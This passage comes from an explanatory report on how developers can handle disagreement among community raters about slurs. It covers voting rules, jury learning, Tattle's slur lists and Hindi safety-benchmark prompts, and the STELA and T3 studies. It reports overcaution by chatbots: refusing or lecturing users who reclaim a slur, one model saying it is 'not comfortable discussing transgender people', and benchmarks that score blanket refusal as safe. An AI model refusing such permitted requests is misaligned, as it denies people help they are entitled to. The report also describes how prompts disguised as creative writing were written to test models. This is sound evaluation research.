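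Disagreement within a community also affects how researchers measure a model's errors. Chance and Chang used the majority judgment in their later audit of the same posts, so some of the "errors" they counted were on posts that had divided the community. Developers could avoid this by storing every rater's answer and reporting results for unanimous and divided posts separately. A model that blocks a post every ingroup rater would allow has clearly made a mistake, but if three would allow the post and two would not, the developer has to decide what the right answer is before calling the block a mistake.

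A low alpha need not make a combined rating unreliable. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that agreement statistics usually describe single raters and so understate the reliability of an average. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average from *k* raters:

reliability = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.17, the average score from six raters has a reliability of 0.55, and reaching 0.80 takes about 20 raters. High reliability means that another panel from the same community would produce a similar average, even if the members disagree with one another. A large panel could therefore reliably produce a score that satisfies none of them.

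### One post and five raters

Dorn and colleagues note that nobody has established how many members of a group must find a use harmful before it counts as harmful. This threshold can determine whether a post is blocked. Suppose five raters score the post "Movie night at mine, [f-word]s, bring snacks" from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and a score above 3 is a vote to block. Three gay men in their twenties each give it a 2, while a transgender woman and a gay man in his sixties each give it a 5. The post would be blocked if two votes were enough, but not if a majority were required.

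| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Three of five would allow it | Allow |
| Average score | (2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 3.2, above 3 | Block |
| Cautious threshold: block if 40% object | 2 / 5 = 40% | Block |
| Veto: block if anyone objects | Two people object | Block |
| Full distribution | 60% allow, 40% block | None, until someone sets a cut-off |
| Model of each rater | Two of the five predicted answers are "block" | Depends on whose predictions count |
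| Jury | Depends on who has a seat | Allow or block |
| Referral to a person | The panel is as divided as five people can be | The reviewer decides |

A majority vote is easy to explain and counts everyone's vote equally. But it ignores how strongly people feel, so it gives a different result from the average here. It can also produce inconsistent labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that when different people rate different texts, one panel may accept a phrase that another rejects. A classifier trained on these labels has to learn from examples that contradict each other only because different people rated them.

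An average score reflects how strongly people feel but can hide disagreement. Five scores of 3 have the same average as 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, although the first panel is lukewarm and the second is deeply divided. People also use scales differently, so someone who often gives 5s has more influence on the average than someone who rarely does.

Keeping the full distribution avoids both problems until the system has to act. It also saves examples that developers might otherwise throw away. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that posts with low agreement still helped train offensive-language classifiers, and that their labels did not behave like random ones. But five people give only a rough estimate of the distribution. If Carl changed his mind, the share in favour of blocking would rise from 40% to 60% and become the majority.

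For referral, a developer needs a measure of how divided the raters are. Davani and colleagues use the variance:

disagreement = (number who would block × number who would allow) / (number of raters)²

A unanimous panel scores 0, and an even split scores 0.25, the maximum. The movie-night post scores (2 × 3) / 5² = 0.24, the highest possible with five raters. A moderator could hold such a post for review, but a chatbot can't pause mid-answer, so its developer would have to refer divided cases to people in advance and write their decisions into the policy. The developer also has to choose the reviewer, because Adam and Dana would decide the movie-night post differently.

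### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

Raters cannot judge every new text, so some systems learn to predict their answers. Davani and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 18 raters, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. When they combined the predictions by majority vote, the F1 score was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained only on majority labels. Predicted disagreement also helped identify likely errors, averaging 0.170 when the classifier was wrong about the majority label and 0.049 when it was right.

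This method needs many answers from each person. The Gab raters labeled about 4,800 posts each on average, while each IYKYK rater labeled 100. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree and models each group, which worked better than majority labels or a separate model for every rater. This could place Dana and Ed together without anyone assuming from their identities that they would agree. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) first predicts which group a text targets, then predicts how members of that group would rate it. Its predictions of their combined rating were 22% better than those of a system that did not model individual raters.

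*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted answers count. The researchers trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, to predict how any of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment. The model works partly like a film recommendation system, drawing on the comment's text, the rater's earlier ratings and the groups the rater belongs to.

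The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people with a certain mix of gender, race and politics. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, so a few unusual juries cannot decide it.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' group memberships was off by 0.81, so their earlier answers improved the predictions more than their group memberships did.

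Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. Compared with the original pool of raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly divisive ones. Some of these differences may come from the new model rather than the juries' makeup, since the ordinary classifier differed in more than its choice of raters.

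The choice of jurors would also decide the movie-night post. A jury of Adam, Ben and Dana would allow it by two votes to one, while a jury of Adam, Dana and Ed would block it. Of the ten possible three-person juries, only the three with both Dana and Ed would block it. The developer could also vary the jury with the text, by reserving seats for transgender people whenever a post concerns them. Another tool finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so the developer can see how easily the decision could change. For the full panel of five, changing one seat would be enough.

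A jury makes it clear whose views count, but the selection can still be unfair. A developer could leave out a group or fill the seats with racists. A company might also design a jury to reach a certain decision and then blame the jury for it. The jurors never see the post or talk to each other, so they cannot change their minds as the *ToxiREX* raters did. Small communities pose another problem, because the program needs enough real raters of each kind to draw from and sensitive personal details about them.

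### The same rules in a model that writes text

Ali and colleagues tested five ways of handling disagreement among people who rate toxicity. They fine-tuned seven language models on the ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

| Ratings used for fine-tuning | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
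| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating also gave the models more examples, and requiring full agreement gave them fewer, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. It is less likely to explain why the average did better than majority vote, since both reduce an answer's ratings to one. Developers therefore have some reason not to discard disagreement. But another language model scored the toxicity, and a lower score is not always an improvement, since a model could lower its score by refusing to write Al's friendly remark in the novelist's scene.

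Another approach is to match the spread of a model's answers to the spread of human opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried it. It makes sense for survey-style questions, where a model could report that opinions differ. Applied directly to slurs, it would make the model write the f-word in about 60% of its replies to novelists, so whether a novelist got the word would depend on chance rather than on the scene. The model would do better to use the distribution to explain that gay readers disagree about the word, then ask what the novelist wants.

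### When a minority within the group always loses

Majority voting is unfair to Dana if she loses for the same reason every time, but not if she loses a single vote. In a series of three-to-two votes, raters would lose 40% of the time on average. If Dana and the other transgender raters each lost 90% of the time, majority voting would be overriding a consistent view within the community. A developer can check for this by counting how often each person, and each subgroup with enough members, is in the minority.

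When a panel decides by majority, the result depends on who is on it. If a panel on the f-slur consists mostly of cisgender gay men who accept the word, their view will win even if nearly every transgender member objects. The developer might then report that "the LGBTQ community" accepts it. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would make that result more stable without giving transgender members any more influence. Reserving seats for smaller subgroups, or reporting a separate result for each subgroup, would help more.

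Averaging a panel's judgments can also override people who have reclaimed a slur and use it affectionately, since they may be a minority within the group. If most of the panel disliked the word, those who had reclaimed it would be outvoted each time, and the model would treat their ordinary speech as abuse.

### When one objection blocks everyone

Letting any member block a text protects people who would otherwise always be outvoted, but it lets the member most likely to object overrule everyone else. The rule also becomes stricter as the panel grows, so a developer who invites more of the community to take part could end up blocking almost everything the community writes. If each member independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a friendly post, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% with five members and 1 − 0.8²⁰ = 99% with twenty.

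The figures from IYKYK suggest that a veto would have a large effect in practice. Raters would report 24% of n-word posts by Black authors. If six raters objected independently at that rate, at least one would object to 81% of the posts (1 − 0.76⁶), though the real share is probably lower because raters tend to object to the same posts. Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective with two voting rules, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1. For n-word posts by Black authors, Perspective's distance was 0.74 from the raters' majority vote but only 0.27 from a rule that reported a post if at least one rater would. A veto would therefore reproduce much of the over-blocking that Black users already experience.

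A veto is easier to defend when it takes little away from other people. If Dana's or Ed's objection stopped a chatbot from using the f-word unprompted, people who like the word could still ask for it, and settings that let each user hide or allow a word would reduce the conflict further. If the objection also blocked the novelist's request, it would remove Al's line to protect people who may never read the scene.

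## Building slur lists and test prompts with the people they concern

Raters usually have no say in which posts they see or what questions they answer. Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group, has tried since 2021 to give people who face online abuse a say in both. It has worked with them to produce a collection of labelled tweets, a slur list and a set of test prompts for language models. Participants have also written about what went wrong.

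### A browser tool and a failed workshop

The work began with Uli, a browser extension for people who receive gendered abuse on social media. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), which helped fund it, Uli blurs offensive words, hides posts and lets users capture abusive tweets.

The team could find no slur list for Hindi, Tamil or Indian English, so it invited activists, academics and community workers to a three-hour online workshop to start one. Arora (2023), a member of the team, calls the workshop a failure in *…the tool is under development…*. There were long silences, and the team ended it half an hour early. Participants doubted that anyone could list the slurs in "a universe of language". They also said that images did more harm than text and that only an urban, English-speaking elite used Twitter. The team then switched from large groups to small ones.

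In one-to-one conversations, activists mostly wanted simple features for Uli. One wanted basic filtering and an archive of abuse to support complaints. The team replied that machine learning was a priority, partly because they had promised it to their funders. Participants could therefore influence how Uli defined abuse, but not whether it used a classifier.

The team also interviewed more than thirty activists and researchers, alone or in focus groups. *The Uli Dataset* explains that they were not worried about over-blocking because Uli protects the person being harassed and changes only what its own user sees. They might have answered differently about a chatbot that refuses a novelist's request. Anyone who reuses Uli's data in a chatbot should know that the people behind it accepted a lot of over-blocking.

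### Three questions about each tweet

Four members of the team, who all identify as people of marginalised genders, drafted the definition of abuse. For three months they labelled small batches of tweets, at first with detailed categories such as body shaming, sarcasm and threats. They dropped most of these because the raters would be activists with other jobs. They kept only the questions of whether a post was gendered abuse and whether it was explicit or aggressive. Once agreement within the team passed 0.3, they invited the outside raters.

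The outside raters' work then changed the questions. They labelled a hundred tweets in pairs, discussed their differences and repeated the exercise two or three times. The tweets did not show who was addressing whom, so each rater imagined a context, and different guesses led to different labels. The team split the first question in two, which left three:

1. Is the post gendered abuse when it is *not* directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
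2. Is it gendered abuse when it *is* directed at such a person?
3. Is it explicit or aggressive?

Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) gives an example of what the first question was meant to cover, a tweet that demeans a man with crude language about a woman's body. The second question is broader, because the raters considered any hate speech aimed at a woman or a queer person to be gendered abuse. The third applies even to a slur used as a joke, so a friendly post containing one could receive the answers "no", "no" and "yes".

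The raters labelled 23,266 tweets between March and July 2022. In all three languages they agreed least on the second question, with alphas from 0.26 to 0.41. Only about a fifth of the tweets had more than one rater, so most labels record one person's opinion. Tattle published each rater's answers separately, so readers can at least see which labels these are.

The questions were also tiring to answer. The team expected raters to rate 40 tweets an hour and imagine several possible contexts for each. Arora recalls one rater congratulating the team on "a perfect torture machine".

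Some raters may have misread the questions. A tweet that is gendered abuse when aimed at a man should still be gendered abuse when aimed at a woman, so answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second makes little sense. The published counts include 1,035 such pairs of answers, about 15% of the cases where a rater answered the two questions differently. Two raters gave 646 of them. *The Uli Dataset* also appears to swap the explanations of the two questions. If the raters' guidelines contained the same error, it could explain some of these answers. Checking for unlikely combinations of answers after the first hundred tweets would have exposed the problem.

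### A slur list with reasons attached

Tattle first used its slur list to find tweets to label, and the list also determined which words Uli blurred. DW Akademie reports that the team spent a year gathering more than 500 terms. In 2023 Tattle began working with four feminist organisations to expand the list and add information about each word. Tattle's *The Collective Journey Continues* (2024) names them as Khabar Lahariya's publisher Chambal Media, Point of View, Nazariya and Feminism in India.

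*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes the sessions that followed in April 2024. Chandhiramowuli followed Tattle's work for eight months and helped with some of it, so this is an insider's account. It examines how Tattle organised the work, not how well the resulting data performs.

Each week, eight to ten contributors met for an hour on Zoom. They talked in small groups, then added slurs to a shared spreadsheet and filled in the details together. The list grew to more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The table shows how an entry might look for a Hindi slur that calls a woman a prostitute. The categories come from the contributors' discussion of such words, and the other values are illustrative.

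| Field | What contributors record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The slur itself | (the Hindi word) |
| Severity | How serious the slur is | High |
| Casual use | Whether people also use it casually | Yes |
| Category | The kinds of prejudice involved | Gendered, sexualised, profession |
| Why it is a problem | A short explanation | It insults women by treating sex work as shameful |

Contributors suggested adding "profession" to the list's ten existing categories: gendered, sexualised, religion, sexual identity, ethnicity, political affiliation, caste, class, body shaming and ableist. They pointed out that some slurs against women also demean sex work, which none of the ten covered. With the extra label, a developer can see that the word affects a second group, whose members should also have a say about it.

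The explanation field could be the most useful one for a language model, which can take a reason into account. In 2024 Tattle also planned to show the reasons to Uli's users, in a pop-up that would tell them why a word was hidden.

The lists seem not to record where a slur is used or whether it has been reclaimed. Dharini Priscilla, who worked on the Tamil list, told Tattle that many Tamil slurs "change even from one city to another". Tattle also acknowledges that some feminists have reclaimed a common slur for sexually active women, but the fields that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mention do not cover this. "Casual use" does not indicate reclamation either, because someone who uses a slur casually may still be insulting people with it.

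Some people will also hesitate to say certain slurs aloud. Tattle's *Slur, Safety and Social Media* describes workshops with over 340 students in Coimbatore, Tamil Nadu. The students argued readily about gender but were uncomfortable discussing caste, religion and class, and they reacted to the Tamil slurs with shock and nervous laughter. A project that relied on such open workshops could collect too few caste slurs, even if those slurs were common online.

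Users can ask Tattle to remove a word from the list if they give a good reason, and they can add words of their own for Uli to hide. Tattle's *Meta Hidden Words and Uli* describes a page from which people can copy the list into the word filter on Instagram or Threads. The filter receives only the words, without their severity ratings and explanations.

### Two thousand test prompts in Hindi

In 2024 Tattle applied the same approach to language models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, was building AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Tattle (2024) describes its part as a pilot project to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. It brought together 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists, for six online workshops of up to 90 minutes each.

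Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes workshops in which contributors wrote prompts a hostile user might type, instead of judging existing posts. The task became harder from week to week. In the first workshop, facilitators asked for prompts that were hateful or might draw a hateful answer. In the second, they asked for prompts that looked harmless, such as requests for help with research or creative writing, and the group produced more than 150.

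Local knowledge made a clear difference. One contributor described a false rumour, spread to disparage Dalits, about B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who headed the drafting of India's constitution. MLCommons had shown Tattle some Hindi prompts from another supplier, and those on hate read like translations from American English. Their language was too formal, and several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India.

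Contributors did not write every prompt themselves.

| How the prompt came about | Hate | Sex-related crimes |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor wrote it in full | 359 | 493 |
| Tattle built it from a stereotype that a contributor described | 223 | – |
| Tattle expanded it from a template | 419 | 274 |
| Tattle's team wrote it | – | 96 |
| A language model wrote the prompt or its template | – | 100 |
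| Tattle varied the punctuation or symbols of another prompt | – | 50 |

Contributors wrote 852 of these 2,014 prompts, or 42%, and their ideas shaped many of the others. A member of Tattle's team checked that every prompt fitted its topic. Tattle had no time or money for contributors to review the prompts, so nobody outside the team confirmed that the expanded templates sounded like things people would really say. Tattle suggests that a fuller project should have an odd number of contributors review each prompt.

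### From sex-related crimes to sexual violence

Contributors had chosen the second topic, sex-related crimes, by vote from a list of five, but many disliked how MLCommons had framed it. MLCommons defined these crimes as sexual assault, sexual harassment, sex trafficking, prostitution and indecent exposure. Tattle first compared this definition with Indian law, which does not criminalize marital rape and defines rape as something a man does to a woman. It then told contributors to include any act they believed was, or should be, a crime in India.

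The contributors asked Tattle for a bigger change, which was to start from violence and power instead of the law, and so to focus on sexual violence. For the next workshop, Tattle replaced the legal framing with questions about who the offender and target were, how they were related, what happened and where.

Contributors also challenged the rule in MLCommons's standard that an answer is safe if it only states facts about a crime. They pointed out that in India it is illegal to identify the victim of a sex crime or to reveal the sex of a fetus, so a true answer could do serious harm. Tattle added prompts to elicit such facts.

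These changes affected the Hindi prompts but not the benchmark's categories, which still include "sex-related crimes". Contributors to a pilot project could reinterpret the category for their own language, but MLCommons chose its name and definition for everyone else.

The prompts also test only for under-blocking, so a model that refused all of them would look safe even if it also refused acceptable requests. Some of the prompts are disguised as creative writing, and training a model to refuse them might also teach it to refuse a novelist who wants a scene with Al and Bob. A project about slurs should therefore also ask contributors for acceptable requests, including ones that resemble the abusive prompts.

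### Pay, exposure and counselling

Tattle paid contributors to the Hindi prompts 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, which Chandhiramowuli and colleagues estimate is roughly ten times the usual rate for such work in India. It paid for attendance rather than per prompt, so nobody lost money by talking instead of writing. This suited people who had useful knowledge but were uncomfortable with shared online documents. Some sent their prompts over WhatsApp, and others described cases that colleagues turned into prompts.

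Tattle paid contributors 1,800 rupees for each 90-minute workshop. Because attendance was lower than it had budgeted for, it shared out the remaining money among them as an extra 932 rupees per workshop, which raised the hourly rate to about 1,820 rupees. Even if all 23 people had attended all six workshops, their pay would have come to about $4,200, or roughly $2 a prompt, not including the cost of staff, translation and counselling.

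Most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied with the pay, and many cared more about the project's purpose, partly because some could afford to. One, an assistant professor, compared the money to a gift and acknowledged that others might see it differently. A writer and policy consultant who had worked on an earlier project turned this one down because the pay was too low.

To limit distress, Tattle opened the documents only during workshops, had people work in groups and aimed to hold no more than one session a week. But it held the three workshops on sex-related crimes within twelve days. Tattle reports that these affected participants more than the workshops on hate did, partly because they were so close together. The short gaps also left the team less time to learn from one session before the next.

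Tattle set aside money for counselling through The Alternative Story, an Indian mental health service, and some contributors used it. Tattle announced the offer only at the end of the workshops, after the hardest sessions. Members of The Alternative Story had also taken part in the workshops, which might make some people reluctant to confide in the service. Another team could avoid both problems by choosing an unconnected counsellor and offering help from the first day.

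### What Tattle could not settle

Good working conditions made Tattle's bids look expensive. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that Tattle did not expect funders to pay for larger datasets made under these conditions. The founder of another data firm told the researchers that new companies win contracts by quoting very low rates, and that those that try to pay fairly lose out. A community project is therefore vulnerable if it depends on a client that can buy cheap translated prompts instead.

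Tattle has also not decided whether to give large companies the slur list for free, so that it protects as many people as possible, or to charge them and share the income with contributors. Most contributors leaned towards free use, some reluctantly. One thought this was unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option", since the companies would not do the work themselves. Another, who had worked with Tattle as a researcher, questioned the licence of the Hindi prompts and wanted more independence from industry.

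Tattle may already have made part of this choice. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology, lists Uli under two open licences. One of them, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone use the material commercially if they give credit, and the owner cannot withdraw that permission. Tattle could attach new conditions only to future versions of anything already released on those terms. Other communities have written licences that require users to give something in return, such as the Kaitiakitanga License and the Esethu License. Anyone starting a new project should look at these before publishing anything.

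Sharing control was harder than sharing the work. Most contributors thought decisions about platforms were outside their expertise and preferred to leave them to Tattle. Many also had more urgent concerns. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one contributor asked Tattle's research lead why online abuse was a problem worth solving. It would be wrong to treat their silence about licensing as consent, but also unfair to expect them to sit on a committee for years. Tattle still has no settled way to govern its datasets collectively.

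### Hired raters and volunteers in other projects

HateLexicon covers more countries than Tattle's list but required less of its contributors. For *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection tasks*, Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023) hired three people in Brazil, four in Germany, four in India and two in Kenya, and paid them all the same rate, which was above the minimum wage in each country. They chose contributors for their knowledge of local society and politics, so the contributors were not necessarily targets of the words.

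These raters supplied 261 terms with short descriptions, checked one another's entries and marked each term as a slur, a name for a targeted group or a neutral word that often appears in hateful contexts. They also persuaded the researchers to allow more than one label per term. A German word for gay men, for example, is both a name that gay men use for themselves and a slur. Of the 50 German terms, 18 are marked as both neutral words and slurs.

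Maronikolakis and colleagues used the list to choose training examples for a small hate speech classifier. They trained it on 96 posts per language, picked either at random or with priority for posts containing listed slurs or group names. Prioritizing those posts raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.52 in Hindi and from 0.53 to 0.55 in German, though the German gain was smaller than the variation between random samples. Using an imperfect list this way is safer than using it to block text, because a wrong entry wastes a training example but doesn't silence anyone.

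*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collects queer slang in context, including reclaimed slurs. The researchers took terms from existing glossaries and searched film subtitles, podcasts and Reddit for sentences containing them. They used a language model to remove sentences that used a word in an unrelated sense, then labelled 5,973 of the rest by hand. Afterwards, they asked 33 volunteers to label 20 sentences each, mostly to check the researchers' own labels.

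The public collection contains 3,405 sentences that the researchers considered harmless. They held back another 121 that seemed to come from ingroup speakers but might be harmful, and they share these only with people who contact them. Maronikolakis and colleagues published their whole list because they reasoned that the words were already widely used. Both choices are defensible, because someone could search for a sentence and find the person who wrote it, which is less likely with a single word.

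Holding sentences back limits testing, since developers most need the borderline cases. The agreement statistic for the volunteers and the lead researcher was 0.79 for a word's meaning and 0.66 for harm, but only 0.22 for whether the writer belonged to the group. That last judgement determined whether a doubtful sentence went into the private set or was dropped, so another team might have kept a different 121 sentences.

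The public sentences are still useful alongside prompts like Tattle's because they reveal over-blocking. The researchers had judged all of the sentences harmless, but two toxicity classifiers flagged 8% and 31% of them. Some of the wrongly flagged sentences contained drag slang such as "throw shade", which is not a slur.

### Steps another team could repeat

1. Write down what the list is for and how much over-blocking its contributors accept. If someone later wants to use it for another purpose, ask them again.
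2. Start with individual conversations and small groups, and be honest about what funders have already decided.
3. Have contributors label a small batch in pairs and discuss their differences, then change the questions before the main work begins.
4. Record each word's severity, categories and reason for inclusion, as Tattle does. For a language model, add where people use the word, any innocent meaning, whether some of the group have reclaimed it, and the date of the last review.
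5. Let contributors add categories, and then go back over the older entries.
6. For test prompts, collect abusive and acceptable requests that use the same words, and have contributors review each other's work.
7. Pay for time, keep sessions short and well spaced, and offer counselling from the start.
8. Agree on credit, licensing and withdrawal before anyone contributes. Tattle named its tweet raters as co-authors except for one who preferred to stay anonymous, and that choice should always be open.

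### Signs that a list has gone wrong

When a lexicon lists an ordinary word only as a slur, that is an early sign of a problem with the list. HateLexicon's Indian section includes "peaceful", which some people use sarcastically for Muslims, and labels it only as a slur. A filter built on that entry would block a sentence about a peaceful protest. The entry needs a second label, as the German word for gay men has, and an example of each use.

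A team can look for similar mistakes by running the list over texts that members of the targeted group have written for each other. If the list flags a large share of these texts, it is harming the people it should protect. Native speakers can check the test prompts. If they say that the prompts sound translated, or are about groups rarely targeted locally, the prompts probably reflect another country's problems.

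Missing slurs are harder to notice than bad entries. A Tamil list whose contributors all come from one city will probably miss slurs from elsewhere, and a list may have few caste slurs because contributors were too embarrassed to say them. Tattle's *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature* describes how people constantly invent new ways to evade moderation, so a list that hasn't changed in a year is probably out of date.

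## Turning group discussions into rules for a model

A written rule needs to state why a text should be blocked and what would have to change for it to be allowed. A label records only that a rater would block the text. People can supply the reasons and conditions by talking through examples of a model's answers, much as Tattle's contributors gave reasons for including each slur on their list.

Labels can also hide what people agree on. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who rates a chatbot's answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but her ratings also depend on her predictions about which answers will help, and those may be wrong. Ratings of answers about slurs could combine aims and predictions in the same way. Suppose two gay raters both want to protect bullied teenagers. One wants a chatbot to refuse any question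 containing the f-slur, while the other wants it to explain the word, because a refusal might leave a teenager with nobody to ask. Their labels would conflict, but a conversation would show that they share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it.

### STELA: focus groups on a chatbot's answers

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-stage method that a Google DeepMind team tried with 44 people in the United States between December 2022 and March 2023. The team held two video sessions for each of four groups: women (12 people), Latino people (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asians (12).

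1. *Choosing conversations.* Four specialists in online hate each listed harmful themes for one community, such as calling Latino people "illegals". The researchers then had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot, which produced hundreds of conversations per theme. They picked six to ten for each session, avoiding any that were obviously harmless or very toxic.
2. *Discussing them.* Participants first rated the chatbot's answers alone, on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate", and gave reasons. In a 90-minute session, a moderator asked them to explain their views and respond to each other, and they then rated each conversation again anonymously. Each community's first session also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers added these before the second.
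3. *Writing rules.* Two researchers separately turned complaints and suggestions into draft rules, then compared their drafts. They kept any rule that only one of them had noticed and merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38.
4. *Checking the wording.* Four specialists compared the rules with what participants had said. A separate review checked the rules against legal, safety and human rights standards, but the researchers kept its feedback out of the final set because they wanted the rules to reflect participants' views.

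One participant complained that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", which the researchers turned into a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. People in three communities objected when the chatbot made assumptions about users. The researchers merged these objections into a rule against assuming a user's identity, preferences or intentions "unless explicitly stated". This exception matters for reclaimed slurs, because a model following the rule could accept a user's statement that he was gay but could not infer it from his slang.

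The sessions produced little about slurs, partly because the researchers had left out the most toxic conversations. The closest result came from Latino participants, who wanted the chatbot to avoid the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants. As Bergman and colleagues report it, the rule has no exception for quotation, so a model that applied it strictly could not accurately quote a politician who used the term. A moderator could have asked participants whether they wanted the rule to cover quotations.

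### STELA's rules and the developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with published rules for three models: Anthropic's Claude (57 rules), DeepMind's Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). They sorted the rules into ten categories, and some rules fitted more than one. The table shows each category's percentage share of each set of rules.

| What the rules ask of the model | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
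|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Be helpful, for example by adding context | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 19.1 |
| Be humble and avoid assumptions | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Be considerate towards the user | 15.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Be factual | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Avoid harming or insulting people | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Be honest about itself | 15.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
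| Keep a professional distance | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Respect human rights | 11.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Put humanity's interests before its own | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The developers focused more on harmful content a model should avoid, while the participants said more about what a good answer should contain. For example, a chatbot attributed the low number of African Americans in technology to their poorer access to computers and the internet. One participant called this answer "partly correct" but objected that it ignored unequal public services for Black schools.

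The percentages are only a rough guide to what each side values. A developer may consider one rule more important than ten others, and two of the researchers devised the categories. Participants discussed only conversations about their own communities, so they had little reason to mention machines seeking power, a topic Claude's rules cover. The developers' rules date from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison is little evidence of what companies' rules contain now.

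Bergman and colleagues did not test their rules on a model. They say it is not yet known whether rules made with communities reduce harm more than a developer's own rules do.

### T3: a catalogue of harms to transgender and non-binary people

*Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025) presents the Transing Transformers Toolkit, or T3. It lists harmful things a language model might do, with advice on how to test for them and what the community would prefer.

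The researchers began by questioning Gemini and ChatGPT, reading a transgender forum on Reddit and searching a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then surveyed transgender and non-binary people in the United States. The main text gives the number of respondents as 120, but according to the appendix, 110 people completed the first part, on their experiences and fears, and 104 completed the second, on difficult cases such as slurs.

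The researchers then held five online workshops with 20 experts, all transgender or non-binary, whose work included research, advocacy and direct support. Over three hours, each group listed harmful behaviours, discussed their consequences and voted on the most urgent. The researchers merged the five lists into one, using categories from earlier work.

T3 covers slurs in far more depth than the other two projects. The 104 survey respondents judged how a model should respond to a user who writes a slur, first when the user is clearly reclaiming it and then when this is unclear. They could approve several responses. The table shows how many thought the model probably or definitely should respond in each way.

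| Possible response | Clearly reclaimed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 33 | 65 |
| Object to the slur and repeat it | 37 | 61 |
| Object without repeating it | 51 | 81 |
| Answer, using a neutral word instead | 74 | 63 |
| Answer, repeating the slur where relevant | 69 | 27 |

The 63 is less reliable than the other figures, because the published answers for that item add up to 110, not 104. Even so, respondents were clearly more willing to let the model repeat a slur when the user was clearly reclaiming it (about two thirds) than when the use was unclear (about a quarter). Most also thought that a model should not introduce such a word unprompted. Respondents split evenly on whether it should never produce a reclaimed slur.

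A rule based on these answers would still have to define "clearly". In one real conversation, a user said they had been on oestrogen for half a year and so didn't mind the t-word, but the model kept reminding them it was derogatory. Most respondents would probably consider this a clear case. A friendly tone with no statement about the user's identity would be harder to judge.

The workshops provided reasons, which the survey counts could not. When the researchers asked one model a question containing the t-word, it replied that it was "not comfortable discussing transgender people". Ungless and colleagues point out that this answer treats transgender people as the problem and doesn't challenge the slur. Experts suggested that models explain where such words come from and whom they target. Contradicting harmful language became one of the toolkit's four priorities, although a model that did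 this every time would also lecture people who had reclaimed a word.

The experts also discussed deadnaming, which means using the name a transgender person had before transitioning. A chatbot had introduced a fictional character as "Sarah, formerly known as Steve". One expert warned that deadnaming a real person could endanger them or make them lose a promotion or their job. Another pointed out a related problem, that models fail to connect information about someone who has changed their name. A ban on old names would address only the first problem. To address both, a rule might let a model use an old name to find information but not include it in the answer unless asked.

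Ungless and colleagues tried part of T3 on existing models, in what they call a "toy example". They put 27 descriptions of people, such as "transgender woman", into 36 creative-writing requests to make 972 prompts. Five models answered them, and Gemini Pro checked the answers for seven harmful behaviours, such as focusing on bad experiences. Only the old GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT refused significantly more often when a prompt mentioned transgender people. The test did not cover slurs, human raters checked only about 2% of the results, and the researchers did not use T3 to change any model.

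### CALMA: letting a group choose its own criteria

The T3 workshops started from the idea of harm, and Bergman and colleagues chose the conversations their participants would judge. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that such choices can limit what people say. They ask participants to work out what matters in a particular use of a model, without giving them a scale such as "helpful" or "toxic".

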